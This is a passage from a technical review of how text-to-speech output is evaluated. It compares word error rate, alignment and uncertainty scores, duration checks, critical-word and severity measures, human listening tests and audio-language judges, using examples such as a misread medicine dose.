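| Correct | at, nine, nine, fifteen, fifteen, fifteen | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Repeats "at nine" | at, nine, at, nine, fifteen, fifteen | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Skips "nine" | at, at, at, fifteen, fifteen, fifteen | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Stops before "fifteen" | at, at, nine, nine, nine, nine | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

The score falls when attention jumps ahead or goes back. But the published algorithm lets the path start and end at any text token, so speech that stops early can still get a perfect score. The algorithm also doesn't penalize a long stall on one token. In practice, attention is spread over many tokens, which lowers scores and makes them harder to interpret.

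To test the measure, Wang and colleagues had CosyVoice 2 speak 400 difficult Chinese sentences from Seed-TTS-Eval and averaged the scores of the five best-aligned heads in each clip. The correlation between this average and WER was 0.638. They report it without a minus sign, but a higher OAS should go with fewer errors, so the correlation is presumably negative.

They then trained a version of the model to raise the score in selected heads, which lowered its WER from 13.6% to 11.5% on the difficult sentences and from 1.94% to 1.76% on ordinary ones. In another version, they used the attention of an existing model as a guide and added a prediction of how much of the text was complete, which lowered the WER on the difficult sentences to 10.0%. Poor alignment therefore causes some of the errors, but many remain after training improves it.

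### Uncertainty

A model's uncertainty about its next token is another possible warning sign. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, measured it as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible audio token, and the sum runs over all of them. H is zero when the model gives one token a probability of 100%, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. A clip's uncertainty is the average of H over its tokens.

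On 200 difficult clips from CosyVoice 2, this average had a correlation of 0.636 with CER (0.649 when calculated from ranks). It therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in CER, which is too little to decide whether a particular clip is correct. The Optimal Alignment Score had almost the same correlation on the same benchmark, but nobody has checked whether the two measures flag the same clips.

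The researchers also listened to some of the failures. Uncertainty was high when the speech turned into babble or moved away from the text, and usually high when it contained a wrong character. But some repetitions had unusually low uncertainty, so repeated speech can look safer than correct speech by this measure. Misplaced pauses showed no consistent pattern.

Liu and colleagues (2025) used the finding to train CosyVoice 2 to prefer sequences it already gave a high probability. With plain random sampling, its CER on the difficult sentences fell from 13.72% to 6.53%. With the model's normal sampling method, which already avoids some repetitions, the CER of a version from the same training run fell much less, from 8.16% to 6.36%.

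During some training runs, the model began to stop too early. The reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so each extra token tends to lower it, which probably explains the early stopping. Training of this kind also makes uncertainty less useful as a check, because it lowers uncertainty directly, whether or not the speech is right.

### A check based on duration

Baroudi and colleagues needed a check that was cheap enough for a large number of clips and didn't depend on a recogniser. They used only the length of the audio. If d is the duration of the synthetic clip, n is the number of words in its text and d_ref is the duration of a human recording of the same text, they flag the clip when

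d / n > 1 second, or d / d_ref > 1.5

If a person takes four seconds to read the clinic's reminder, the first condition flags a synthetic version longer than 11 seconds, and the second flags one longer than six. Saying "on January fourth" twice would add only about a second, so the rule would miss it. The rule has no lower limit on duration, so it can also miss skipped words and early stops. Slow but correct speech can trigger it, and the researchers' audit shows that the flagged rates are too high. The rates are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a system fails.

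They applied the rule to an hour of speech from each of four collections: LibriSpeech audiobooks, AMI meetings, acted emotional dialogue from IEMOCAP, and air traffic control radio from ATCO2. The systems were Chatterbox, XTTS-v2, F5-TTS, and Qwen3-TTS in two modes, one with the voice prompt's transcript and one with only a speaker embedding. In the main condition, the voice prompt was a different utterance from the one the system had to speak, as in practice.

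The rule flagged 4.1% of Qwen3-TTS clips in transcript mode and 2.5% in embedding mode. It flagged 18.5% of XTTS-v2 clips, and almost all of those were radio or emotional speech, where utterances are short. A benchmark of audiobook sentences would have missed most of these failures.

### A wrong word in the voice prompt's transcript

The experiment from the opening section, in which Baroudi and colleagues planted a wrong word in the prompt's transcript, helps explain why the transcript mode was less reliable. In one version they altered the original word slightly, and in the other they replaced it with a fixed, unrelated word.

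| Transcript of the voice prompt | Clips that the duration rule flagged |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1% |
| One word slightly altered | 9.0% |
| One word replaced | 14.4% |

The 1.1% for correct transcripts is lower than the 4.1% in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The increase within this experiment is still large, and it depends heavily on transcript length. With a replaced word, the rule flagged 65% of clips with three-word transcripts and fewer than 20% of clips with transcripts of more than eight words.

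The collections show the same effect. After a replacement, the rate rose from 0.8% to 21.2% for the emotional speech and from 1.6% to 15.2% for the radio speech. Transcripts in these two collections averaged 11 and 12 words. For audiobooks and meetings, whose transcripts averaged 34 and 84 words, the rate stayed below 1.5%. An hour of short utterances contains many more clips than an hour of long ones, so the overall rate of 14.4% mostly reflects the emotional and radio speech.

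The researchers also transcribed the output with Whisper large-v3 to look for the replacement word. They found it in 7.0% of the output overall, with rates of 12.2% for emotional speech, 6.1% for radio speech and less than 2% for each of the other two collections. Whisper might invent a stock phrase but is unlikely to produce this particular word by chance, so the word was probably spoken in these cases.

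The planted word's position suggests how it gets into the new speech. It was in the middle of the transcript, but in 96.6% of the cases it appeared in the first third of the new speech, and it never appeared in the last third. The input in this mode combines the transcript with the new text, so the model has to determine how much of it the speaker has already said. With a correct transcript, every word of the prompt has matching audio, and the first unspoken word is the first word of the new text. A planted word has no matching audio, so the model may treat it as still unspoken and say it before starting on the new text.

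Baroudi and colleagues similarly attribute the planted words to attention that leaks from the prompt while the model is still continuing it. They did not measure the attention weights, so this is an inference, but it fits the position of the words better than a random failure would. It also explains how an extra word can be fluent and in the right voice but absent from the text the user wanted to hear, since the word was already in the input.

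Leaked words can't explain all the failures. The rule flagged twice as many clips as contained the planted word, and some of the rest were probably false alarms or other kinds of disruption. The rule also flagged clips from the embedding mode, which uses no transcript from which words could leak.

Many users transcribe the prompt with a speech recogniser, so a recognition error can cause a spoken error in the output. Baroudi and colleagues recommend the transcript mode only for clean recordings with a checked transcript of more than ten words, and the embedding mode for short, noisy or untranscribed ones. Very long prompts can also cause errors. In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, the share of Qwen3-TTS clips with a WER above 30% rose from 5% with voice prompts under 15 seconds to 26% with prompts of nearly two minutes.

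## Small substitutions that change the meaning

Suppose the clinic also sends medicine instructions: "Take fifteen milligrams of the syrup with breakfast, and you should not drive or drink alcohol until the following morning." The text has 20 words, and three speech models each make one mistake reading it.

| What the model says | Mistake | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take fifteen milligrams of syrup …" | "the" is missing | 5% | 2.9% |
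| "Take fifty milligrams of the syrup …" | "fifteen" becomes "fifty" | 5% | 2.9% |
| "… you should drive or drink alcohol …" | "not" is missing | 5% | 2.9% |

Dropping "the" does no harm, but saying "fifty" more than triples the dose, and dropping "not" makes the message recommend what it should forbid. All three clips have a WER of 5% because every edit has the same weight. They also have the same CER, since each mistake happens to take three character edits in 102 letters. Exact match doesn't separate them either, because all three clips fail.

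Critical words, such as "fifteen" and "not", are words whose replacement changes what a listener would believe or do. Errors in them are also hard to notice by ear. A patient would recognize babble as an error, but "take fifty milligrams" sounds like a normal instruction even if the text said "fifteen".

### How an average hides them

Most words in a text are not critical, so they dominate the average. Let q be the share of critical words, c the error rate on them and e the error rate on all other words. Leaving insertions aside,

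WER = qc + (1 − q)e

Suppose 5% of the words in a text are critical. A hypothetical model that misreads 0.5% of the ordinary words and 10% of the critical ones has a WER of 0.98%, while one that misreads 1% of each has a WER of 1%. The first model has a slightly lower WER but gets ten times as many critical words wrong.

Recognisers show the same effect on real speech. In *mu-bench*'s recordings of calls to a banking agent, callers gave a name, code, date, amount or similar detail in 1,706 of 4,270 utterances. Across six commercial recognisers, these utterances had a lower WER than the rest (15.0% against 18.7%), but more of them contained a significant error (28.6% against 17.0%). Part of this gap comes from the definition of a significant error, which includes any misspelled part of a name or code.

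Two recognisers with nearly the same WER can also differ on critical words. *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on German survey interviews. Parakeet and Phi-4 had WERs of 11.1% and 11.2%, but Parakeet transcribed 72.7% of the number words correctly and Phi-4 80.6%.

### Figures, units and dates

Many critical errors start in verbalisation, before the model produces any sound. Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, studied this step on its own by training neural networks to imitate the output of Google's rule-based verbaliser on Wikipedia text. One network got 99.3% of about 92,000 English test items right, but 93% of the items were either ordinary words to leave unchanged or punctuation to turn into silence. It got about 94% of the rest right.

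A network of a different design reached 99.7% and still made mistakes of the same sort. The table has examples from both.

| Written form | The network's reading | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| £900 million | "nine hundred million euros" | Pounds became euros |
| 60 | "six" | The number is ten times too small |
| 82.55 mm | "eighty two one five five meters" | "Point" became "one", and millimetres became metres |
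| 2 mA | "two million liters" | Milliamperes became millions of litres |
| 11/10/2008 | "the tenth of october two thousand eight" | The month should be November |

Sproat and Jaitly attribute the wrong units to the way neural networks learn which words are alike from the contexts they appear in, which is normally a strength. "Pounds" and "euros" both follow amounts of money, so the network treats them as similar and sometimes produces one for the other.

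Preferring likely text doesn't correct such errors. The 99.3% system proposed readings, then used a language model to choose among them in context. For about 71% of its errors, the correct reading was among the proposals, but the system chose another. If the proposals include both "twenty seconds" and "twenty kilograms", either may fit the surrounding sentence.

The remedy was a grammar of about 150 lines that lists the allowed readings of measurements and sums of money. For "24.2kg" it accepts "twenty four point two kilograms" (or "kilogram") and rules out every other unit. With this filter, accuracy rose substantially on measurements and money and stayed the same on the other classes.

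Language models have since become much better at reading numbers. In the experiment where Claude Opus 4.8 learned six invented number systems, Li and Sproat also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model released eight months earlier. It did very poorly on three of the systems when it reasoned out the answers, and it got almost no numbers completely right when it wrote a program to produce them. The ability is therefore recent, and a small, cheap verbaliser may lack it.

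Verbalisers in current use still garble some amounts. According to *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), the rule-based WeText splits "$1,890.125375" into an amount ending in "point one dollars" and a separate number, "twenty five thousand three hundred and seventy five". Replacing WeText with GPT-4.1-mini solved many such problems, but some errors remained.

A language model can also change words that needed no verbalisation. *TontaubeV1* warns of this even though its optional verbaliser has instructions to preserve the wording. Because a separate verbaliser outputs text, a program or an editor can compare that text with the original before the speech model receives it.

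Live conversation often leaves no time for that. Async's *How Accurately Do Commercial Streaming Text-To-Speech Models Pronounce Non-Standard Text?*, a benchmark from a company that sells speech models, tests services that must start speaking within milliseconds of receiving the text. The speech model itself then has to work out how to read "$4.99".

### How well current speech models read written forms

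Xiang and colleagues tested this ability with 1,375 Chinese and English cases, and their English results have little relation to WER. The table compares these results with the WERs the paper lists for the English half of Seed-TTS-Eval. The other columns give the percentage of expressions read correctly.

| System | WER | All cases | Numbers, dates, times | Money | Abbreviations | Codes and addresses | Formulas and units |
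|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.24 | 60.5 | 78.7 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 47.1 | 44.1 |
| Dots.TTS | 1.30 | 46.9 | 67.7 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 1.50 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 1.54 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 82.8 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 45.1 |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84 | 48.6 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 42.0 | 25.2 |
| CosyVoice 3 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.21 | 54.2 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 55.5 | 37.4 | 32.2 |

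LongCat-AudioDiT has a better WER than Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS but reads only 7.4% of the expressions correctly, compared with Qwen's 65.7%. Even the best system fails on about a third of them. Someone who chose a voice for a bank or a pharmacy by its Seed-TTS-Eval score could easily pick one that can't read prices.

These percentages don't measure how often dangerous errors occur, because the cases are deliberately difficult and an awkward reading of a version number may still be understandable. The grading is also indirect, because Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't hear the audio. It compared a speech recogniser's transcript with a list of acceptable readings, and a transcript that contains "€99.99" in figures reveals little about what the voice said. Small gaps between systems are therefore unreliable, but the indirect grading is unlikely to explain a gap as large as LongCat-AudioDiT's.

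A test can better target dangerous errors by listing wrong readings as well as right ones. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (Luo, 2026) does this for 992 expressions in artificial Chinese news sentences. For example, the voice should read the sports result "96-91" as the Chinese for "96 against 91", not as the range "96 to 91". Three recognisers transcribe each clip, and each transcript counts as correct, wrong or unknown depending on which listed reading it contains. The clip itself counts as correct or wrong only if at least two transcripts agree.

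Seven commercial services read between 24.4% and 87.9% of the expressions correctly. On the 224 sports scores, the best service got 99.6% right and four others got none right, mainly because they read the scores as ranges. Listeners would still hear both numbers, but the sentence would no longer report a result.

The unknown cases affect the scores a lot. Microsoft's Azure had 750 correct readings, none wrong and 242 unknown. Its accuracy is 75.6% if the unknown cases stay in the denominator and 100% if they don't. Luo keeps them in so that a service can't gain from expressions the recognisers fail to resolve. But this also lowers a service's score when the recognisers fail, so readers need both figures.

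### Asking listeners about the facts

A speech model can also be given the right text and say a similar-sounding word instead. "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in stress and in the final consonant, so clipping the end of "fifteen" can make it sound like "fifty". *SP-MCQA* (Tee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners hear such details correctly.

The test uses 550 paragraphs from American public radio news, each 65 to 260 words long and containing at least one number of three or more digits and at least two capital letters beyond those that start sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote 2,688 multiple-choice questions about names, dates, places and amounts, and people removed the faulty ones. Every question has a correct answer, two plausible wrong ones and "Other". A wrong option might sound like the right one ("eighty" for "eighteen") or fit the context equally well ("Wednesday" for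 "Thursday").

Four speech models generated audio of the paragraphs, and the original broadcasts served as a comparison. Forty listeners, all native English speakers or very high scorers on an English listening test, heard the paragraphs and answered the questions in writing. At least two listeners heard each version, and if their answers differed, up to two more listeners heard it. The researchers used Whisper large-v3 to calculate word error rate (WER).

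| Speech | Correct answers | WER | Chose a specific wrong answer | Wrongly chose "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original broadcasts | 92.0% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 90.4% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| MaskGCT | 89.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| F5-TTS | 87.1% | 11.3% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| FishSpeech V1.4 | 81.2% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 11.9% |

FishSpeech had the lowest WER of the four models but also the lowest accuracy on key information, while CosyVoice 2 had the second-highest WER and the highest accuracy. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, don't support the explanation that FishSpeech speaks clearly but swaps one number or name for another.

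Listeners chose a specific wrong answer 6.9% of the time for FishSpeech, less often than for MaskGCT or F5-TTS and close to the 6.3% for the broadcasts. They chose "Other" in 896 of FishSpeech's 1,414 wrong answers, and "Other" answers account for about 91% of its extra errors compared with CosyVoice 2.

Listeners' comments suggest that the information was often missing. One wrote that the passage mentioned no data, and another heard "Talladega" without the state after it. Tee and colleagues attribute this to dropped words and cut-offs around forms such as "Ala.", which FishSpeech omitted and CosyVoice 2 read correctly as "Alabama". Some substitutions were also counted under "Other" because the spoken word was not among the options, as when the voice said "2" instead of "2,000". The 91% is therefore an upper limit for omissions.

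Such omissions barely affect WER. The paragraphs average about 57 seconds, or very roughly 145 words, and each has about five questions. FishSpeech had more "Other" answers than CosyVoice 2, and the difference corresponds to about one extra missing detail in every two or three paragraphs. If each detail is two words long, that adds only about half a percentage point to WER. CosyVoice 2 sometimes added a short noise at the end of each sentence, which can raise WER by more than that without making any fact unclear.

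The study is good evidence that a low WER can go with a serious loss of information, though it tested only four models and newer versions of some exist. It provides little evidence that speech models replace words with plausible but wrong ones. Listeners chose answers that fit the context but were factually wrong in 1.0% to 1.5% of cases for the speech models and 1.2% for the broadcasts. They chose similar-sounding answers in 3.2% to 4.1% of cases for the models and 3.6% for the broadcasts. Since the broadcasts contain the right words by definition, most of these mistakes probably came from the listeners, the questions or imprecise cuts in the recordings. Such substitutions are well documented in neural verbalisers, but this experiment doesn't show that they are common when models turn words into sound.

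### Entity error rate

The oldest way to emphasize important words is to score names separately. An entity error rate is the number of incorrect entities in the transcript divided by the total number in the reference.

In *From Speech to Subtitles*, Lucca, Corso and Pierri (2025) calculated the entity error rate of four speech recognisers on 50 hours of Italian television. They used a program called spaCy to find 13,463 names of people, organisations and places in the professional subtitles. For each name, they then searched the recogniser's transcript for the most similar word within five seconds of the name's position in the subtitles. The recognisers had mean entity error rates of 10% to 15%.

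Such a rate is easy to explain and needs no manual marking, but it depends on what the program recognises as an entity. The clinic's sentence contains no names, so a program that detects only people, organisations and places would find nothing to score. A program that also detects quantities would find "fifteen milligrams" and catch the change to "fifty". Neither program would catch the missing "not", because negation is not an entity.

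The matching step can also cause false alarms. In one example from Italian television, the recogniser wrote "Vibo-Valenzia" for the town of Vibo Valentia. This is an error in subtitles, but in a round-trip test it may only be a different spelling of a name that the voice said correctly.

### Distance between sentence meanings

Another approach compares whole sentences. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (2021) describes how SemDist, one such measure, compares the embeddings of the reference and the transcript. In the form that Schrottenbacher's team uses, it is

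SemDist = 1 − (r · t) / (|r| |t|)

Here r and t are the embeddings of the reference and the transcript. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

*Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) notes that SemDist and the related BERTScore match people's judgements of transcripts much better than WER does, but that a cosine similarity is harder to interpret than an error rate. Both metrics are sensible choices for an overall impression of whether a transcript is usable.

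Semantic distance metrics are poorly suited to finding critical errors. In an example from *Semantic Distance* (2021), the reference is "she is so cute". The transcript "heat is so cute" has a distance of 0.0112, and "he is so cute" has a distance of 0.0031. "He" gets the smaller penalty even though it changes who the sentence is about and a listener, who would notice "heat", would probably believe it.

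Negation causes a similar problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) adds "not" to a 44-word sentence about whether funding may be available, and the cosine similarity between the original and the negated version is still 0.98. A version that differs in two words but stays affirmative has a lower similarity, 0.96. In a long sentence, one word has little influence on either the embedding or WER.

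Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check of this kind inside a working software system. The check was meant to catch changes in meaning by flagging any rewritten instruction whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 instructions whose meaning had changed, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96.

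Choosing a better threshold would not have helped. With a useful measure, an instruction with a changed quantity should nearly always score as less similar to the original than a faithful rewording. This happened only 16% of the time in one set of texts and 7% in another. For negation, the figures were 43% and 44%, close to the 50% expected from chance. The similarity score mostly reflected how much of the wording had changed, and a faithful rewording replaces many words while a changed quantity may replace only one.

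In a round-trip test, harmless differences are also small, often a missing article or a variant spelling, so the comparison is a little fairer. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups ranked the pairs correctly 79% to 90% of the time. Each condition had only ten pairs. Even if the figures hold up, a check that misranks one pair in five or ten is too weak for instructions about medicine.

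*WER is Unaware* (2025) raises the same concern about conversations between patients and clinicians, where one wrong negation or drug name can reverse the meaning even when WER is low. It adds that measures designed to reflect meaning may also fail to separate such errors from harmless ones.

### Weighting errors by severity

The measures so far don't account for what a listener would do after hearing the error. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for speech recognisers that does. In an example similar to the clinic's, a transcript that changes "depart at fifteen" to "depart at fifty" keeps nearly all the wording but gives the wrong departure time.

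One scoring method divides differences between a reference and a transcript into three tiers. Tier 0 differences leave the situation unchanged. Tier 1 differences affect how the listener takes the message but not the outcome, and tier 2 differences change the outcome, for example by leading to a different decision. The most severe difference determines the base score, from 0 to 2, with steps of one third for borderline cases. The number of differences can then raise the score by less than another third.

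The important choice is to score a text by its worst error instead of an average. A hundred missing articles then can't count as much as one wrong dose, and the wrong dose counts the same however long the text is. LASER, an earlier measure that Lu's team discusses, distinguishes harmless from harmful errors but divides the total penalty by the length of the text, so one serious error in a long passage has little effect on the score.

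Lu and colleagues used a large language model to help label examples, then trained a smaller model to predict the score, so every run gives the same result. The severity labels still depend on the large model's judgement.

The benchmark of banking calls uses a simpler scale of significant error, minor error and no error. A language model compares each transcript with the reference, and the final score is the share of utterances with a significant error. On 1,847 transcripts that native speakers also rated, the model agreed with them with a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.53 when every remaining difference was treated as significant. But the model missed about 24% of the errors that people considered significant, and smaller models missed around 40%.

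A severity score also forgives any change that preserves the meaning, so for verbatim fidelity it can only supplement WER.

### A critical-word error rate

A critical-word error rate applies the ordinary formula to the important words alone:

Critical-word error rate = (S_c + D_c + I_c) / N_c

N_c is the number of critical words in the reference. S_c is the number of those words that the transcript replaces, D_c is the number it omits, and I_c is the number of critical words it adds, such as an extra "not". Without I_c, a model could turn "take the syrup" into "do not take the syrup" and still get a perfect score.

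Suppose the tester marks "fifteen", "milligrams" and "not" in the clinic's sentence. The table compares the candidate measures on the three mistakes from the start of this section. The severity scores follow from the tier definitions, and the entries for embedding distance are expectations based on the examples above.

| Measure | "the" missing | "fifteen" becomes "fifty" | "not" missing |
|---|---|---|---|
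| WER | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Entity error rate, names only | Nothing to score | Nothing to score | Nothing to score |
| Entity error rate, names and quantities | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Embedding distance | Small | Small | Small |
| Severity | Below 0.33 | 2 or slightly more | 2 or slightly more |
| Critical-word error rate | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The severity score and the critical-word error rate both separate the harmless mistake from the dangerous ones. An advantage of the critical-word rate is that anyone can repeat the count by hand. A single sentence has too few critical words for a meaningful percentage, so the tester should divide the total critical-word errors by the total critical words in the whole test set.

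"One hundred and fifteen" has four words, and getting any of them wrong makes the whole number wrong. It is therefore better to score each number, date or name as one item, and count it as wrong if any part is wrong. Async scores more than 2,200 items this way and also reports the share of sentences in which every item is right. That share matters more to the person who receives the message. If each item has an independent 1% chance of error and every message contains three items, about 3% of messages contain at least one wrong item.

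For each item, the tester should list the acceptable readings and the most likely wrong ones in advance. A transcript that matches none of these goes into a separate count of unresolved items, as in the Chinese news benchmark.

### Who decides which words are critical

One objection is that the list of critical words is subjective. One tester might add "alcohol", "drive" and "morning" to the list for the clinic's sentence, and another might leave out "milligrams". A developer could also choose words that a particular model says well.

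Rules for whole categories remove much of this freedom. Before generating any audio, a tester can decide to mark every number, unit, date, time, name, currency and negation, and then publish the marked texts with the results. People agree fairly well on at least one of these categories, negation. Pairs of annotators who marked negation words in the German interviews reached 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa. The rule should also include words that express obligation, because changing "must" to "should" was among the changes that the similarity check in Frias's audit handled worst.

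The categories will still leave out some dangerous words. Swapping "before" and "after", or "withhold" and "administer", can make an instruction wrong, though none of these words is a number or a negation. Only errors on the list should count toward the rate, but a person should review every error. In a test of 1,000 sentences of 20 words each, a WER of 1.5% means about 300 differences. Someone can review them all in an afternoon and record any dangerous error outside the list.

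WER also involves a judgement about importance, because it gives an error in "the" the same weight as an error in "not". Few people would defend that weighting for a message about medicine.

### Recognisers and critical words

More seriously, the recogniser may write the expected word where the voice said a wrong one, and this repair rate can be high for the expressions on the list. Its false alarms are also concentrated in those expressions. The best independent recogniser in Schrottenbacher's comparison had a WER of 8.0% on the German interviews, but it missed 6.8% of the negation words and 13.2% of the number words. Clean synthetic speech should be easier. Even so, if a voice misreads 0.5% of numbers and the recogniser mishears another 3%, about six out of seven reported errors will be false.

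Longer audio gives a recogniser more context, which reduces false alarms but also helps it guess the expected word. All nine recognisers missed 13% to 23% of single-word lines, while those that received the recordings in short segments missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words. A checker can use both long and short audio by transcribing the full clip and a few seconds around each critical item, then listening wherever the two transcripts disagree.

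Scoring can also repair errors. The banking benchmark has a language model rewrite each transcript into the format of the reference, so that "CN六五三" and "C N 6 5 3" match. Because the model is given the reference, it sometimes replaces an error with the correct text. It did this for 12 of the 263 significant errors (4.6%) in the transcripts that people rated. For critical words, a fixed list of acceptable forms is safer than a free rewrite.

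None of these steps reveals a speech error if every transcript shows the intended word anyway. People have to listen for those errors, and a short list of critical words makes this practical. A random sample of 500 messages with three marked items each has 1,500 items to check. At about five seconds per item, one pass through all of them, including those the recogniser marked as correct, takes a little over two hours.

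## Human listeners, audio-language judges and scores without a transcript

In a dictation test, people listen to synthetic speech without seeing the text and type the words they hear. A program compares what they typed with the reference text and calculates a word error rate, as in a round-trip test. The result shows whether listeners hear the intended words, and it isn't affected by a recogniser adding words or correcting mistakes in the speech.

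People repair unclear speech too. If a voice slurs the last word of "take the tablets with a glass of water", almost every listener will type "water". To prevent this, researchers use semantically unpredictable sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. A program fills a fixed pattern, such as "The [adjective] [noun] [verb] the [noun]", with random common words to produce something like "The late spoon painted the river". The voice can use ordinary rhythm and stress because the grammar is normal, but no word helps a listener guess the next. Someone who doesn't hear "spoon" clearly may type "moon", which counts as an error. The sentences have to be short because listeners can't use the meaning to remember them. The Blizzard Challenge used such sentences for years to compare the intelligibility of its entries.

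Listeners make more errors on nonsense sentences than on ordinary text, so these error rates are useful for comparing voices but not for estimating how many words a patient would miss. The sentences also contain no prices or dates, so they don't test verbalisation. In ordinary text, many critical words are hard to guess from context anyway. Nothing in "Doctor Patel will see you at nine fifteen" makes "fifteen" much likelier than "fifty", so a listener who types "fifty" probably heard it. But if the voice drops the "not" from "you should not drive or drink alcohol", some listeners will probably fill it in.

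Listeners' mistakes can also cause mismatches. The ten students who transcribed speech for Yang and colleagues had an error rate of 1.09% even on human recordings. One wrong transcript is therefore weak evidence against a voice, but it is strong evidence when three listeners independently type "fifty". Using three listeners is slow. At 30 seconds per sentence, they need a total of 25 hours for 1,000 sentences. The multiple-choice questions that Tee and colleagues used require no typing, but they check only the facts they cover.

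### Why opinion scores reveal little about wording

In most listening tests, listeners instead rate each clip from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners normally don't see the text, so a wrong word spoken fluently may not lower the score. According to Yang and colleagues, many papers don't state whether listeners rated naturalness or overall quality, and the scores of good systems cluster near the top of the scale.

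*Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (Ulgen, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared WER with listeners' ratings for about 3,000 clips from SOMOS, a collection of synthetic speech from 200 neural systems. For single clips the correlation was 0.32, so WER accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. The correlation rose to 0.62 for scores averaged by system. Systems that often garble words therefore tend to get lower ratings, but a single clip's rating is a poor guide to whether its words are correct.

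Programs that predict opinion scores from the audio have the same weakness. In *EmergentTTS-Eval*, Deepgram's Aura-2 had the highest predicted score, 4.33, but a WER of 16.8%. An ElevenLabs voice had a predicted score of only 3.55 but a lower WER, 11.2%.

Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, tested four of these programs on deliberate errors. They had GPT-5 change sounds in the phonetic spelling of a sentence, so that "seed" became "seeb", and a commercial speech model read out the result. Three linguists then judged whether each clip had the right sounds. On 110 clips, half of them with an error, none of the programs' scores had a statistically significant relationship with the linguists' verdicts. Their scores did change sharply when the researchers inserted glitches into the audio.

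### A judge for spoken codes and amounts

An audio-language judge is a language model that takes audio as input and grades it according to written instructions. Unlike a recogniser, it can use the reference text and can look for particular kinds of error named in the instructions.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) uses such a judge to test voice agents, which are programs that handle phone calls. Simulated callers rebook flights, deal with a healthcare employer's personnel office, or ask for IT support. For each call, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, receives the text that the agent's speech model had to say in each turn and a recording of only the agent's side, with the silences cut. It compares the two word for word, focusing especially on details such as confirmation codes, dates and amounts of money. The call's log marks likely interruptions, and the judge must ignore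 words that an interruption kept the agent from saying.

Some agents generate speech directly and produce no separate text. For these, the judge receives the caller's words and the data the agent looked up. It checks only whether the agent pronounces details from those sources correctly, and turns without such details don't count. These agents can drop an ordinary word without losing points, so their scores aren't comparable with those of agents that have a separate speech model.

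Each rated turn scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the call's score is the average. A call needs at least 95% to pass, so a single bad turn fails any call with fewer than 20 rated turns. Raising the pass mark to 100% left the benchmark's pass rates unchanged, so in practice a call needs to have no errors to pass.

Most of the errors the judge found were in codes and numbers. One speech model, Sonic 3, consistently read the airport code LAX as "LEX". Kokoro dropped the A when it spelled out "MEAL". GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the last digit off a ten-digit number, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live put the name "Pavel" in the middle of a visa petition number.

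To validate the judge, two linguists listened to 63 conversations and rated them. They had the same intended text as the judge but did not see its verdicts. The judge agreed with the linguists (kappa 0.777) about as closely as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.754).

But the linguists had also read the text. If seeing "fifteen" leads both them and the judge to accept a blurred "fifty", they will agree and the error will pass. The agreement figures therefore can't show how many errors both missed. The best agent with a separate speech model averaged 98.9%, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of its turns. But when real errors are this rare, false alarms could still be a large share of the flags.

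The scores also depend on more than the voice. The speech model Voxtral averaged 98.3% in one agent and 91.3% in another, so its turns were flagged about five times as often in the second. The two agents used different recognisers and language models, so they gave Voxtral different texts, some of which may have been harder to read. Errors in the reference text can also affect the scores. Bogavelli and colleagues checked a sample of the verdicts by hand and found few false alarms, mostly in turns near interruptions, where the logs gave the wrong text.

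### Judging two recordings side by side

*EmergentTTS-Eval* uses a judge to decide which of two recordings is better. Its 1,645 texts fall into six categories: questions, emotions, foreign words, complex syntax, complex pronunciation, and paralinguistics, which covers sounds such as "hmm", stuttering and drawn-out vowels. Language models wrote most of the texts by expanding a small set of examples and then making each text harder in three rounds. The 245 texts for complex pronunciation contain web addresses, phone numbers, formulas, units, abbreviations and tongue twisters.

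For each text, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the text, detailed grading instructions and two recordings in random order. One comes from the system under test and the other from a fixed baseline, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. The judge scores each recording from 0 to 3 and names a winner or declares a tie. With n comparisons, the result is

Win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / n

A system that is as good as the baseline gets 50%.

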